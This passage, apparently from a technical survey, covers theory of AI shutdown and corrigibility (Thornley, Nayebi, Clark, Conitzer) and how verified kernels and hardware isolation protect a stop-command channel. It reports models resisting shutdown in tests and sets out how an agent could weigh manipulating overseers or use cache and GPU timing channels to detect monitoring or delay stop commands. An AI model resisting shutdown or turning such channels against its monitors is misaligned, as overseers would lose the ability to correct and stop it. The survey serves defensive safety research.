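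They also analyse causal indifference, a relative of utility indifference in which the agent prepares both for being stopped and for carrying on, while ignoring its own influence over which happens. It handles the overnight jobs from the previous section correctly. Adding the values with the button unpressed and pressed gives 10 + 2 = 12 for jobs that obey the stop command and 10.01 − 1,000 = −989.99 for jobs that ignore it, so the agent keeps the halting code. But the agent has no reason to keep the operator properly informed, so vigilance remains an assumption.

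Obedience covers everything between the request and the shutdown. If a network fault can lose the command, the probability that a request leads to shutdown is below one, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem therefore assumes a reliable command path, which engineers have to establish separately.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, starts from an agent's preferences and asks when they will lead it to interfere. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent somebody from pressing it, or try to cause a press. It believes that the probability of a press is g, f or h respectively, with f < g < h. If P is what the agent expects after a press and N is what it expects otherwise, its options are

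leave: gP + (1 − g)N

prevent: fP + (1 − f)N

cause: hP + (1 − h)N.

The First Theorem is that an agent meeting six conditions will reliably choose "prevent" if it prefers N to P, and "cause" if it prefers P to N. The agent must think at least one step ahead, have transitive preferences, and prefer a higher chance of whatever it likes better. Its preference between two prospects must not depend on what else is available, and moving probability between equally good prospects must make no difference to it. It must also not mind tampering with the button as such.

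If the button is isolated so that nothing the agent does affects the chance of a press, then f = g = h and the theorem does not apply. But these probabilities are the agent's beliefs, so the agent must also believe that it cannot affect the button. An agent that wrongly thinks it can block a well-isolated button may still try, and may damage other things in the process.

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between P and N, but the Second Theorem shows that such cases are rare if preferences are complete. Completeness means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts for any given length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a short life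 to 2 in a long one. Of the 36 pairs of a short life with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6, so it has a reason to care about the button in at least 30.

The Third Theorem concerns costs. Write ⟨i, j⟩ for utility i now and j later, and let e, k and l be positive. Suppose the agent is patient in the sense that

it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, and ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩.

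If its preferences are also complete and transitive, then at least one of these must hold:

- it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it will give up e now to avoid a shutdown later; or
- it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it will give up e now to bring about a shutdown later.

A useful fact-finding agent should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. If an empty day before shutdown makes no difference to it, it will also give up today's 50 facts to avoid being shut down tomorrow and discover 101 instead. More patient agents will sacrifice more, but an agent with no patience is useless for long tasks. Thornley concludes that an approach based on impatience works only if manipulating the shutdown button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. Isolation is one way to increase the sacrifice required.

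An alternative is to train the agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. Training might teach the agent to avoid blocking the button but leave it willing to mislead the operator or build copies of itself that ignore the button. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it has an unusually good opportunity.

### Incomplete preferences

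The Second and Third Theorems both assume completeness, so Thornley has explored dropping that assumption. A person may be unable to rank a job abroad against a job near family, and may still be unable to if the job abroad pays slightly more. If the person had been exactly indifferent, the extra pay would have decided it. An agent with this kind of gap in its preferences between short and long lives can prefer more facts to fewer without acquiring a preference about when it shuts down.

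*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to train such agents in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that lengthens the game. They reward two things. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given how long the game lasts. Neutrality is

−Σ P(length l) · log₂ P(length l),

which is highest when the agent makes every possible length equally likely. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

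*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this training makes agents less productive. Suppose a game offers one coin if it is short and two if it is long. An ordinary agent lengthens the game and gets two coins, while a neutral agent lengthens it half the time and averages 1.5. Both score perfectly on Usefulness, because the measure does not penalise an agent for ending up with the short game.

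The neutral agent in this game still presses the shutdown-delay button half the time, which is a further difficulty for a correction channel. Because the agent has no preference about how long it runs, it has no reason to give anything up for a delay, but that does not stop it from pressing the button when doing so requires no sacrifice.

### What a request changes

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also disputes how much the First Theorem proves about dangerous situations. Thornley's agent compares being shut down with carrying on when nobody has asked it to stop. A request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, so an agent that cares about the outcome may come to prefer shutdown, as in the off-switch game. An agent may also object to ignoring a request as such, even if it would have preferred to carry on had nobody asked. Similarly, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete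 Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes, assuming that utilities add up, that no robot can be both useful and easy to shut down unless its preference about shutdown depends on the instruction it receives.

Tests on older models provide some evidence that asking a model to allow shutdown makes it less likely to resist. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that resistance in three models disappeared when the instructions explained how to shut down, or why. No serious harm was at stake in these tests, so they indicate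 little about what a model would do if obeying meant abandoning something it strongly valued.

The reply to Thornley therefore depends on training having produced an agent that cares enough about what people want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that an imperfectly aligned agent may still care enough about people to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This is plausible, but it depends on the particular system, and no theorem establishes it.

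### Ranking deference above the task

Designers can also reward deference directly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a recipe for rebuilding an existing goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. Each action has one version that rejects updates and one that accepts them. The new reward for either version is

(value of the action under the old goal if the agent rejects updates) + (δ if it accepts them),

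where δ is a small positive bonus. If a repair is worth 10 and sabotaging the update server first would cost 1, sabotage scores 9 and the repair with updates accepted scores 10 + δ. Sabotage gains nothing because the calculation already assumes that the agent could reject updates for free.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five utilities, each with its own weight:

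1. **Deference (U₁):** +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting without permission or turning itself off.
2. **Switch access (U₂):** a penalty for any change in the expected chance that the off-switch works.
3. **Truthfulness (U₃):** +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution (U₄):** a penalty for changing what could still happen afterwards, according to a chosen set of measures.
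5. **Task (U₅):** ordinary usefulness, which never exceeds B in size.

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. It plays Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, in which the agent and the human each see only part of the situation. Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information can make an ordinary agent less willing to wait, because the choice to wait itself gives the human information.

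Nayebi's theorem for a single round states that, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal agent waits for the human, preserves access to the switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible changes. It pursues the task only within those limits. One of the required gaps is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

Under this condition, an agent that acts without permission loses 2α₁, which is more than it could gain from the last three utilities combined. The result holds even if the human is irrational, because the agent is rewarded for waiting whatever the human decides. However, Nayebi also proves that an agent can defer perfectly and still harm people on average, and guarantees a benefit only by adding Carey and Everitt's assumptions of vigilance and caution.

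Real agents learn imperfect versions of their utilities and plan imperfectly. For T rounds, Nayebi proves the bound

P(failure) ≤ ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where ε combines the learning and planning errors, C depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ is again the discount factor.

This theorem can apply only if γ is below 1/9, which means that the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the sum of the weights, with the last weight multiplied by B. The third margin is always smaller than α₄, and W is always larger than 4α₄ because the first three weights all exceed the fourth, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1. With γ = 0.1, five rounds multiply ε · C by 11,111. The theorem was designed to overcome Thornley's trade-off between patience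 and safety, but it still covers only impatient agents.

The bound is also weakest on the switch itself. Its definition of failure includes acting or turning off without waiting, lying, and incurring a caution penalty, but not losing access to the switch. α₂ does not appear in any of the safety margins either. The framework allows but does not require designers to include the switch among the measures that the caution penalty protects. Doing so would fix part of the problem, because any loss of access that the agent expects would then count as a failure.

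The switch-access penalty could still miss a loss the agent does not expect, because it compares the agent's own predictions about whether the switch works. For example, the maintenance agent might delete a configuration file without knowing that the stop command depends on it. If its model of the system lacks that dependency, its prediction does not change, so it receives no penalty even though the switch no longer works. Training on more examples helps only if they include such dependencies.

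Average accuracy isn't enough either, because Nayebi's theorem assumes a limit on the largest error in any history. The abstract describes utilities learned to a small mean-squared error, but a utility that is wrong by 2 in one case per million has a mean-squared error of only 0.000004. If that error makes disabling the switch look harmless, a capable planner may seek out the case where it occurs.

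Finally, Nayebi considers an agent that an attacker has modified, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions. The proof uses the halting problem. If an agent runs a program and misbehaves only when the program finishes, predicting its misbehaviour means predicting whether the program will finish, which no algorithm can do for every program. The theorem does not rule out verifying one particular design, and Nayebi also proves that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. But a modified agent may no longer have the five utilities, which leaves only isolation to protect the switch.

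### The veto as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that good goals are not enough to make an agent welcome human control. Let X be how fully the agent expects to achieve its goal if nobody intervenes, v the probability that people intervene, and L the average loss to the goal when they do. The agent then expects

X − vL,

which falls as v rises. Clark's first claim is that this holds for any agent with a settled goal that takes time and does not depend on human welfare. "Settled" is a strong condition. It means that the agent sees no value in correction, either as information about its goal or as a way to catch its own mistakes. Clark concedes that the claim is nearly true by definition once its conditions are in place.

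The second claim goes further and concerns an agent whose goal is human welfare. Such an agent has no reason to remove humanity, since that would defeat the goal. It may still have a reason to make people less likely to use their veto, unless its idea of welfare includes their informed control over the agent. If the goal is to maximise total welfare, the harm of manipulating overseers may count for very little because they are so few. Clark estimates that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ roughly 20,000 people, out of a world population of 8.1 billion.

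Whether the agent acts on this reason depends on the price. Clark's formula for the net gain from an attempt to weaken the veto is

qΔ − c − p(D − vL),

where q is the chance of success, Δ the loss avoided, c the cost, p the chance of provoking an intervention and D the loss that would follow. Suppose v is 5% and L is 40, so the veto costs the agent 2 on average. An attempt to make operators less watchful costs 0.3, has an 80% chance of saving 1.5, and leads to a loss of 50 if they discover it. With a 1% chance of discovery, the agent gains 0.42. With a 10% chance it loses 3.9, so it does better to comply.

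Clark distinguishes people's capacity to intervene from their propensity to do so. An isolated command path can protect only the capacity. But based on the numbers, it seems that independent monitoring can deter an agent that hasn't been made safe by changing its goals, because monitoring makes discovery more likely.

The argument does not cover an agent that expects its overseers to catch its errors, because the veto can benefit such an agent. It also excludes agents with incomplete preferences. Clark acknowledges that nobody knows how common settled goals are in real systems. The argument identifies a possible incentive, but it cannot predict what any given system will do because the formula's values are unknown.

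### An agent that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops an earlier idea of making shutdown the agent's main goal. The agent works inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the agent escape. Between the two is a simple button that shuts the agent down. An agent too weak to reach the button pursues its second goal of being helpful. For example, the designers might set up a public website that triggers shutdown when anyone visits it. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access could then achieve its main goal at once by visiting the site.

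Conitzer describes an agent by a list of its capabilities and offers an informal theorem. For every dangerous set of capabilities c, suppose there is a weaker set a such that:

- any agent with at least the capabilities in a can escape the inner sandbox;
- people test an agent with capabilities b, where a < b < c, before building anything stronger;
- that agent immediately escapes and presses the button; and
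- people then stop building stronger agents.

People will then never build an agent with capabilities c, because the test of the weaker agent would have stopped them first. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions that designers foresee every dangerous ability, progress does not skip the warning stage, and developers accept the warning. Conitzer worries that developers might instead strengthen the inner sandbox after each shutdown to get a useful agent back.

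Specifying the goal is also difficult. An agent whose only goal is to press the button might find a way to press it and keep running, while one whose only goal is to be off might choose a destructive way to shut down. Before stopping, it might create other agents to make sure it stays off. People might also depend on a system for years before it worked out how to shut itself down.

The design violates Thornley's requirement that an agent not try to cause its own shutdown, and it needs a button that works whenever the agent reaches it. It helps little with a weak agent that causes ordinary damage, such as deleting the wrong database, because that agent cannot reach the button. The operator still needs a way to send it commands from outside.

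## Isolation proved in software: the seL4 kernel

Most results about agents' incentives assume that a stop command reaches the mechanism that carries it out. In practice the command passes through software, which may run on the same computer as the agent. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the two apart by controlling memory and processor time for every other program. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies a rule of thumb of one to three faults per thousand lines of code to mainstream operating systems, which have tens of millions of lines and so probably contain thousands of faults.

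A separation kernel is far smaller than a conventional operating system kernel. It divides a computer into partitions and allows only communication configured in advance. seL4, developed at the Australian research organisation NICTA, is a general-purpose kernel of roughly 10,000 lines that engineers can configure as a separation kernel.

### Capabilities and a one-way path

Programs on seL4 can act only through capabilities. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a page of memory or a thread (a running sequence of instructions), with a set of rights over it. A program without a capability for another program's thread cannot stop that thread or change its registers. Programs cannot forge capabilities, because the kernel keeps them in memory that programs cannot write to.

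When the computer starts, one initial program holds all the authority. It creates the partitions, hands out capabilities and then destroys itself.

Suppose the operator's control software runs in a command partition and the maintenance agent in an agent partition. The initial program gives the agent a read-only capability for a page that the command partition can write to. It also gives the command partition a send-only capability to notify the agent. The control software can write "stop" to the page and alert the agent, but the agent has no capability that lets it write back.

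Notifications never make the sender wait. seL4 also offers synchronous messages, which complete only when both sides are ready. If the control software sent "stop" as a synchronous message, it would have to wait until the agent chose to receive it.

The agent can't take the command partition's processor time either. Partitions run in a fixed rotation with time slices of fixed length, so if the agent starts a thousand extra programs, they only share the agent's own slice. Memory works similarly. Heiser explains that seL4 keeps no general pool of memory for itself, so a program that wants the kernel to create an object has to supply the memory from its own share.

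### Proving that the code matches its specification

The first proof, by Klein and colleagues (2009), established functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. For every starting state and every sequence of events,

states the code can reach ⊆ states the specification can reach.

A program called Isabelle/HOL checked each step of the proof, which has 200,000 lines for about 8,500 lines of code. The proof took about 25 person-years, or 11 by Heiser's count, which leaves out the reusable tools the team built.

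Functional correctness doesn't imply isolation, since code can faithfully implement a specification that lets one partition overwrite another. But it allowed the later teams to prove isolation for the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and then apply the result to the code. By contrast, the machine-checked information flow proof for INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial separation kernel, covers a handwritten model, and only a careful informal argument connects that model to the code. A programming mistake could therefore make the kernel insecure without invalidating the proof.

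### The integrity theorem

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proved two further properties. Both refer to a policy, a graph that shows what authority each component has over the others. The integrity theorem states that a component's call to the kernel changes only what the policy allows that component to change. The authority confinement theorem states that no component can gain authority beyond the policy. Together they cover a run of any length, because the same policy limits every call.

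In the one-way arrangement, the agent has only read authority over the command partition. Nothing in that partition changes while the agent runs, whatever calls it makes. The proof took about 10 person-months and revealed no violation in the kernel.

A "stop" message will stop only a cooperative agent. To stop an uncooperative agent, the control software needs power over the agent's threads, and the theorem treats programs with that power differently. Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks and must keep the networks separate. A small program called the router manager switches networks by tearing down a large, untrusted Linux router and starting a fresh one.

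The integrity theorem's conditions don't allow one component to have complete control over another, so the theorem applies while the Linux router is running but not while the router manager is. Software that can kill an agent would be in the same position as the router manager. The theorem would still limit the agent, but engineers would have to verify that software separately. This is feasible if the software is small, and they would not have to verify the agent.

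### The information-flow theorem

Even with a limit on writing, the kernel might reveal one partition's data in its reply to another, because it reads data from all over the machine. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues ruled this out for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. They assumed that all programs running after setup are malicious and work together, and that the attacker knows the kernel's code and the whole configuration. The result therefore applies to any agent, however capable, as long as the theorem's other assumptions hold.

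The property they proved is called nonleakage, a relative of intransitive noninterference. Let s and t be two states that the system can reach, and let p be any partition. Then for every number of steps n,

if s and t agree on the scheduler's state and on every partition in sources(n, s, p), then p has the same contents n steps after s as n steps after t.

A partition's "contents" here include anything it has permission to read elsewhere. The set sources(n, s, p) holds the partitions that may affect p during those n steps. It is computed backwards from the last step, starting with p alone. Each step adds the partition that was running if the policy lets that partition influence any already in the set.

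The order of events matters, as it does in Haigh and Young's purge. If the agent may influence a monitor and the monitor may influence an archive, the agent is a source for the archive only if it runs before the monitor. In the one-way arrangement, no other partition may influence the command partition, so its only source is always itself.

Nonleakage compares two runs of equal length, whereas Goguen and Meseguer's purge compares a run with a shorter one. A purge-based definition would require that a partition never learn that another had run at all. That requirement makes little sense for seL4, where the schedule is fixed and all partitions may know it, so each can work out how many steps the others have taken. One step covers everything a partition does between two timer ticks, so the count shows how long a partition ran but not what it did. The agent learns only that the command partition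 has had its usual turn, which happens whether or not the operator has pressed anything.

The team proved nonleakage with unwinding conditions, the single-step checks described earlier. The work took about 51 person-months, and 23 of those went to the problem that noninterference can fail when programmers settle choices a design left open. The specification left open several choices that programs could observe, any of which could leak information, and the code settled some of them using data inside the kernel. Murray and colleagues rewrote the specification to settle those choices, then updated the earlier proofs to match.

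### Altering a stop and learning of one

The integrity theorem is most directly relevant to altering a stop command, because it guarantees that the agent cannot write to the place where the command is stored. The information-flow theorem adds protection against indirect influence, in which a kernel call could return a different result depending on what the agent had done and so change how the control software behaves.

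The information-flow theorem covers whether the agent can learn of a coming stop, but it guarantees no secrecy under the one-way arrangement. The policy treats each partition as a unit, so once the agent may read one page of the command partition, the theorem no longer guarantees the secrecy of anything else there. To keep a stop secret, a company would have to remove the path to the agent and stop the agent by other means, such as a power relay that only the command partition can operate.

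The information-flow theorem requires the policy's conditions to hold for every partition, so it doesn't apply to a system in which the control software has direct power over the agent's threads. A relay also avoids this problem, because it lets the control software stop the agent without that power.

Both theorems apply whether or not the order in the command partition is correct, so the kernel protects a mistaken "continue" exactly as it would a correct "stop".

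### What the theorems assume

The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel, lists the assumptions behind the proofs in *What the Proofs Assume*. The figures below for assembly and boot code come from it.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | A memory fault changes a capability, or data passes through a register that the model leaves out |
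| The compiler translates the C code correctly | The program that runs differs from the one the team verified |
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct | Switching partitions leaves one partition's data where the next can read or change it |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code are correct | The kernel starts in a state that the theorems don't cover |
| The initial program sets up the policy correctly | A stray capability gives the agent a route that the policy doesn't show |

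Engineers can remove some of the proof's assumptions. On 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors, an automatic tool proves that the compiled kernel matches its C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. On 32-bit Arm, a verified program can also set up the policy.

The model assumes one processor core and lets only one partition run at a time, but on several cores the agent and the control software could run simultaneously. seL4 has a multicore version, but it doesn't support the fixed partition schedule, and according to the seL4 Foundation's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation*, the developers don't expect it to satisfy strong intransitive noninterference.

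The seL4 theorems assume that no device uses direct memory access. Many devices can read and write memory without going through the processor, so they bypass the kernel's checks. An agent in control of such a device could use it to overwrite the kernel. Network cards and the accelerators that run large AI models normally work this way. The theorems therefore fit a small separate computer that holds the control software better than they fit the servers that run the model.

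The proof also assumes that the initial setup keeps partitions from communicating through an outside device. The disk that the agent and the control software shared in the data centre would violate this assumption.

The theorem holds only if all interrupts are off except the timer's. An interrupt is a signal from a device that makes the processor pause its current work, and seL4 does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Software therefore has to check its devices at intervals. If four partitions have slices of 10 milliseconds each, a stop button pressed just after the command partition's turn goes unnoticed for about 30 milliseconds. That delay is short enough for most purposes, but designers have to include it in any deadline.

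**Partitions must not send each other synchronous messages.** These messages always carry information both ways, because the sender finds out when the receiver is ready. The policy therefore has to treat a synchronous link as two-way, though Murray and colleagues proved that such a link reveals nothing to anyone else.

The isolation proof assumes that no partition can destroy a channel, an assumption that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object when somebody deletes the last capability for it. Suppose the command partition deletes its capability for the notification channel. If the agent still has one, the channel survives, but if the agent has already deleted its own, the kernel destroys the channel. The command partition can observe which of these happened, so the agent has sent one bit backwards along a one-way channel.

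To fix this, the initial program puts a spare copy of every capability that crosses a boundary in a store that no partition can reach. No partition can then delete the last copy, and the kernel behaves the same way each time. This also makes the channels permanent, so an operator can't cut an agent off from the monitor by destroying the link between them while the theorem applies.

### Running past the end of a time slice

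The fixed schedule has a known flaw that lets one partition delay the start of the next. seL4 turns interrupts off while it carries out a call, so a partition that makes a call just before its slice ends keeps the processor until the call finishes or reaches a point where the kernel checks for interrupts. If the agent's slice comes right before the command partition's, the agent can slightly delay the control software and vary the delay. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because the model counts timer ticks and not the time between them.

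Murray and colleagues describe a fix called a "yellow light", in which the kernel refuses calls near the end of a slice. It must start refusing them early enough for the longest possible call to finish, so the designers need a reliable upper bound on how long calls take. With such a bound, the fix would eliminate this channel. The team left it for later because it reduces performance, and how much of a reduction is acceptable depends on the system. A cruder option is to forbid kernel calls inside partitions, as traditional separation kernels do.

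seL4 has had a bound of this kind, but researchers first calculated it for Arm processors that are now mostly obsolete. Heiser reports that they have recently redone the analysis for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors. For a stop command, the bound is useful even without the yellow light, because it limits how long a single late call can hold up the control software. Other timing channels, such as those through the processor's caches, also fall outside the theorem, and the next section covers them.

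### The state of the proofs in 2026

Each type of processor needs its own proofs. In 2026 the company Proofcraft finished the security proofs for 64-bit Arm by proving confidentiality, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, explains that the confidentiality proof needed new techniques because some data sits in processor registers that can keep their contents when the kernel switches between programs.

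| Processor type | Correct C code | Integrity | Confidentiality | Correct compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no | no |

The proofs cover particular configurations on these processors. The bottom row covers the processors used in most of the world's servers. The multicore version of seL4 is not verified on any of them. Researchers are instead working on a proof for a simpler design in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 with its own share of memory. Some computers have an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. This could allow the ban on direct memory access to be relaxed, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows that no verified configuration includes an IOMMU.

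A newer version of the kernel can also give each task a strict budget of processor time. Proofcraft completed that version's functional correctness proof on RISC-V in 2026.

The record so far suggests that the proofs work and that problems come from their assumptions. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, but people have found small defects in every class of unverified code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two more defects, both of which affected verified configurations. One, in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm, could crash the whole system. The other, in the code that switches between programs, could let one program overwrite a register value belonging to another. Both were in code that the proofs assume to be correct, and the release fixed them. The next release followed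 an audit of code outside the proofs, for which Anthropic reported some of the problems.

A crash stops both the agent and the correction channel's control software if they share a computer. If the agent runs elsewhere, it keeps running without a working stop command.

Proofs like these still take a lot of work, although AI may change that. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching.

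Most AI agents run on rented cloud servers, where the closest counterpart to seL4 is Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine. It is a small component of the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. Every access to a virtual machine's memory must go through it. Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) describe about 330,000 lines of Isabelle models and proofs for the engine. They proved that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the others' private state, and they proved a form of noninterference for confidentiality that allows only permitted releases of information.

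The engine is already in use on Amazon's Graviton5 servers, so its proofs apply to the kind of machine an agent might run on. In other respects they cover less than seL4's. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists the compiler's correctness among the assumptions, and the proofs do not yet cover the management of attached devices. They do cover starting, running and tearing down a virtual machine. Tearing down a virtual machine is an effective way to stop an agent inside it, but the proofs don't establish who is allowed to request this. An agent that holds the company's cloud credentials might be able to tear down the machine that runs the control software.

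## Timing and shared processor hardware

The seL4 proofs do not model time, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges, so they cannot rule out timing channels. Two programs that share no memory may still share a processor, and each can change how fast the other runs.

### How programs affect each other's speed

Main memory is slow, so a processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small and fast. New data displaces old data when a cache is full. If the maintenance agent and the control software take turns on one processor core, the agent can fill the cache during its turn and displace the control software's data, so the control software runs more slowly at the start of its next turn. The agent can also detect that its own data has been displaced and infer that another program has been active.

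Other components also keep traces of recent activity. Branch predictors use past behaviour to predict which instruction comes next, and prefetchers predict which data a program will need and load it early. The translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores the memory locations of recently used pages. Ge and colleagues contrast these with interconnects, the buses and on-chip networks that link cores to memory. Interconnects keep no traces but have limited capacity, so a program on one core can slow a program running on another at the same time.

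The first danger for a correction channel is that the agent learns of an intervention. If a monitoring program becomes busier whenever the operator opens an investigation, the agent may detect the extra activity. Ge and colleagues note that such side channels generally carry far less information than covert channels through the same hardware, but a single bit is enough to reveal an investigation.

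The second danger is delay. In one of Ge and colleagues' experiments, a timer set by one program interrupted another program during its turn. An agent can also leave the cache full of changed data, which the processor must write back to memory before it can clear the cache for the next program. On a small research processor, this took up to 18,646 cycles, or about 19 microseconds at a typical clock speed. That delay hardly matters for a command that a person took several seconds to send. Delays through the interconnect are harder to bound, because Ge and colleagues found no mainstream processor that could strictly divide the interconnect's capacity.

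A leak can also give the agent control. If stop and continue commands are digitally signed, an agent that learns the signing key can forge them. Researchers usually demonstrate that a processor's isolation has failed by extracting passwords and encryption keys.

### Spectre and Meltdown

To save time, processors predict what a program will do next and start doing it. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results. The discarded work can still leave traces in the cache, and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks recovered secrets from those traces. Before 2018, hardware and software designers generally assumed that discarded work could not reveal secrets. Spectre exploits wrong predictions about a program's path. Meltdown exploited processors that let discarded instructions use the kernel's data before a permission check took effect.

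Spectre weakened the distinction between covert and side channels. Ge and colleagues describe the attack as building a Trojan, a program that leaks secrets on purpose, from fragments of innocent code. A monitor with no malicious code or programming errors could therefore leak secrets to the agent as though it had been designed to.

Intel responded with new instructions for clearing the branch predictor and the first-level data cache. Ge and colleagues report that their defence, described below, stops Spectre attacks between partitions, but that Meltdown and a related attack called Foreshadow required hardware changes.

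### Processor flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Cloud companies rely on processors to separate a server's host software from the virtual machines it manages. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) showed that this separation was incomplete. According to their summary, quoted in a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2025), the branch predictor in every AMD Zen processor fails to distinguish the host from its virtual machines. A malicious virtual machine could read the host's memory at 32 bytes per second and obtain disk encryption keys in about 18 minutes, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*. That rate is 256 bits per second, more than twice what the Orange Book treated as high.

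The repair clears the branch predictor when a virtual machine returns control to the host. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports a typical slowdown of about 1%. The flaw also affected some older Intel processors, for which Intel (2025) recommended existing protections delivered through Linux updates.

Software cannot fix some processor flaws. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) describes caches that leak data in chips from the Chinese manufacturer Loongson. A program inside a virtual machine could extract the host's data, and the attack can recover disk encryption keys and password hashes. Owners have to replace the processor or turn off hyperthreading, which lets one core run two programs at once. Loongson has fixed the flaw in its 3A6000 model with minimal effect on performance.

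Manufacturers can also be wrong about which chips are safe. AMD had said that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two flaws disclosed in July 2025. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD has since corrected this and disclosed a third flaw. The flaws may let a program infer data belonging to other programs or the kernel on the same core. Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines, but customers had to patch their operating systems and then stop and start each machine, because a reboot was not enough. AMD warns that the fix may reduce performance. A company that runs its control software on such a machine needs another way to stop the agent during the restart.

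*SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors, exploits gaps in the fixes for this family of flaws to extract data from confidential virtual machines, which the processor is supposed to protect even from the host. The attacker needs privileged software, so an agent confined to an ordinary virtual machine could not use it. But a company that doesn't trust the host cannot assume that a confidential virtual machine will keep its signing keys secret.

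In September 2026 the research group VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a new form of Spectre that affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Kovacs (2026) explains in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that it targets just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs. Browsers and operating-system kernels contain these compilers. Underhill (2026) reports in *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* that the attack can leak the hash of a Linux administrator's password within minutes. A hash is a scrambled form of the password, and an attacker can test guesses against it.

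### Accelerators

Large AI models, and monitors that are themselves AI models, run on accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one accelerator into hardware-isolated partitions that different customers can use. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tests this feature on the GH200, which combines an accelerator with a conventional processor. The GH200 counts how often the accelerator uses each region of the processor's memory and moves busy pages into the accelerator's own memory.

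The partitions shared the counters and the driver software that moves the pages. Cooperating programs in separate partitions could communicate through the counters at about 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5% of bits wrong. They could also communicate through delays in the driver at about 8,100 bits per second, with 4% wrong.

The side-channel results are more relevant to a monitor that isn't cooperating with the agent. Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified which workload another partition was running, including which language model, with around 90% accuracy or better. They also estimated how many tokens (pieces of text) the model was processing, with an average error of 4.6. An agent with this information might be able to tell that a monitor had started reading a long transcript. The same shared driver also lets one customer's activity delay another's page transfers.

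Nvidia replied that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust one another don't share NVLink, its high-speed interconnect. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that their attacks don't require a shared NVLink. Even a coarse leak could let the agent detect covert monitoring.

Giving the monitor its own accelerator may not be enough if both accelerators are in the same server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a timing channel between GPUs that have no NVLink connection. The signal passes through the server's main memory system and depends on how much memory a program uses, not just on how much data it moves.

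### Time protection: partition, flush and pad

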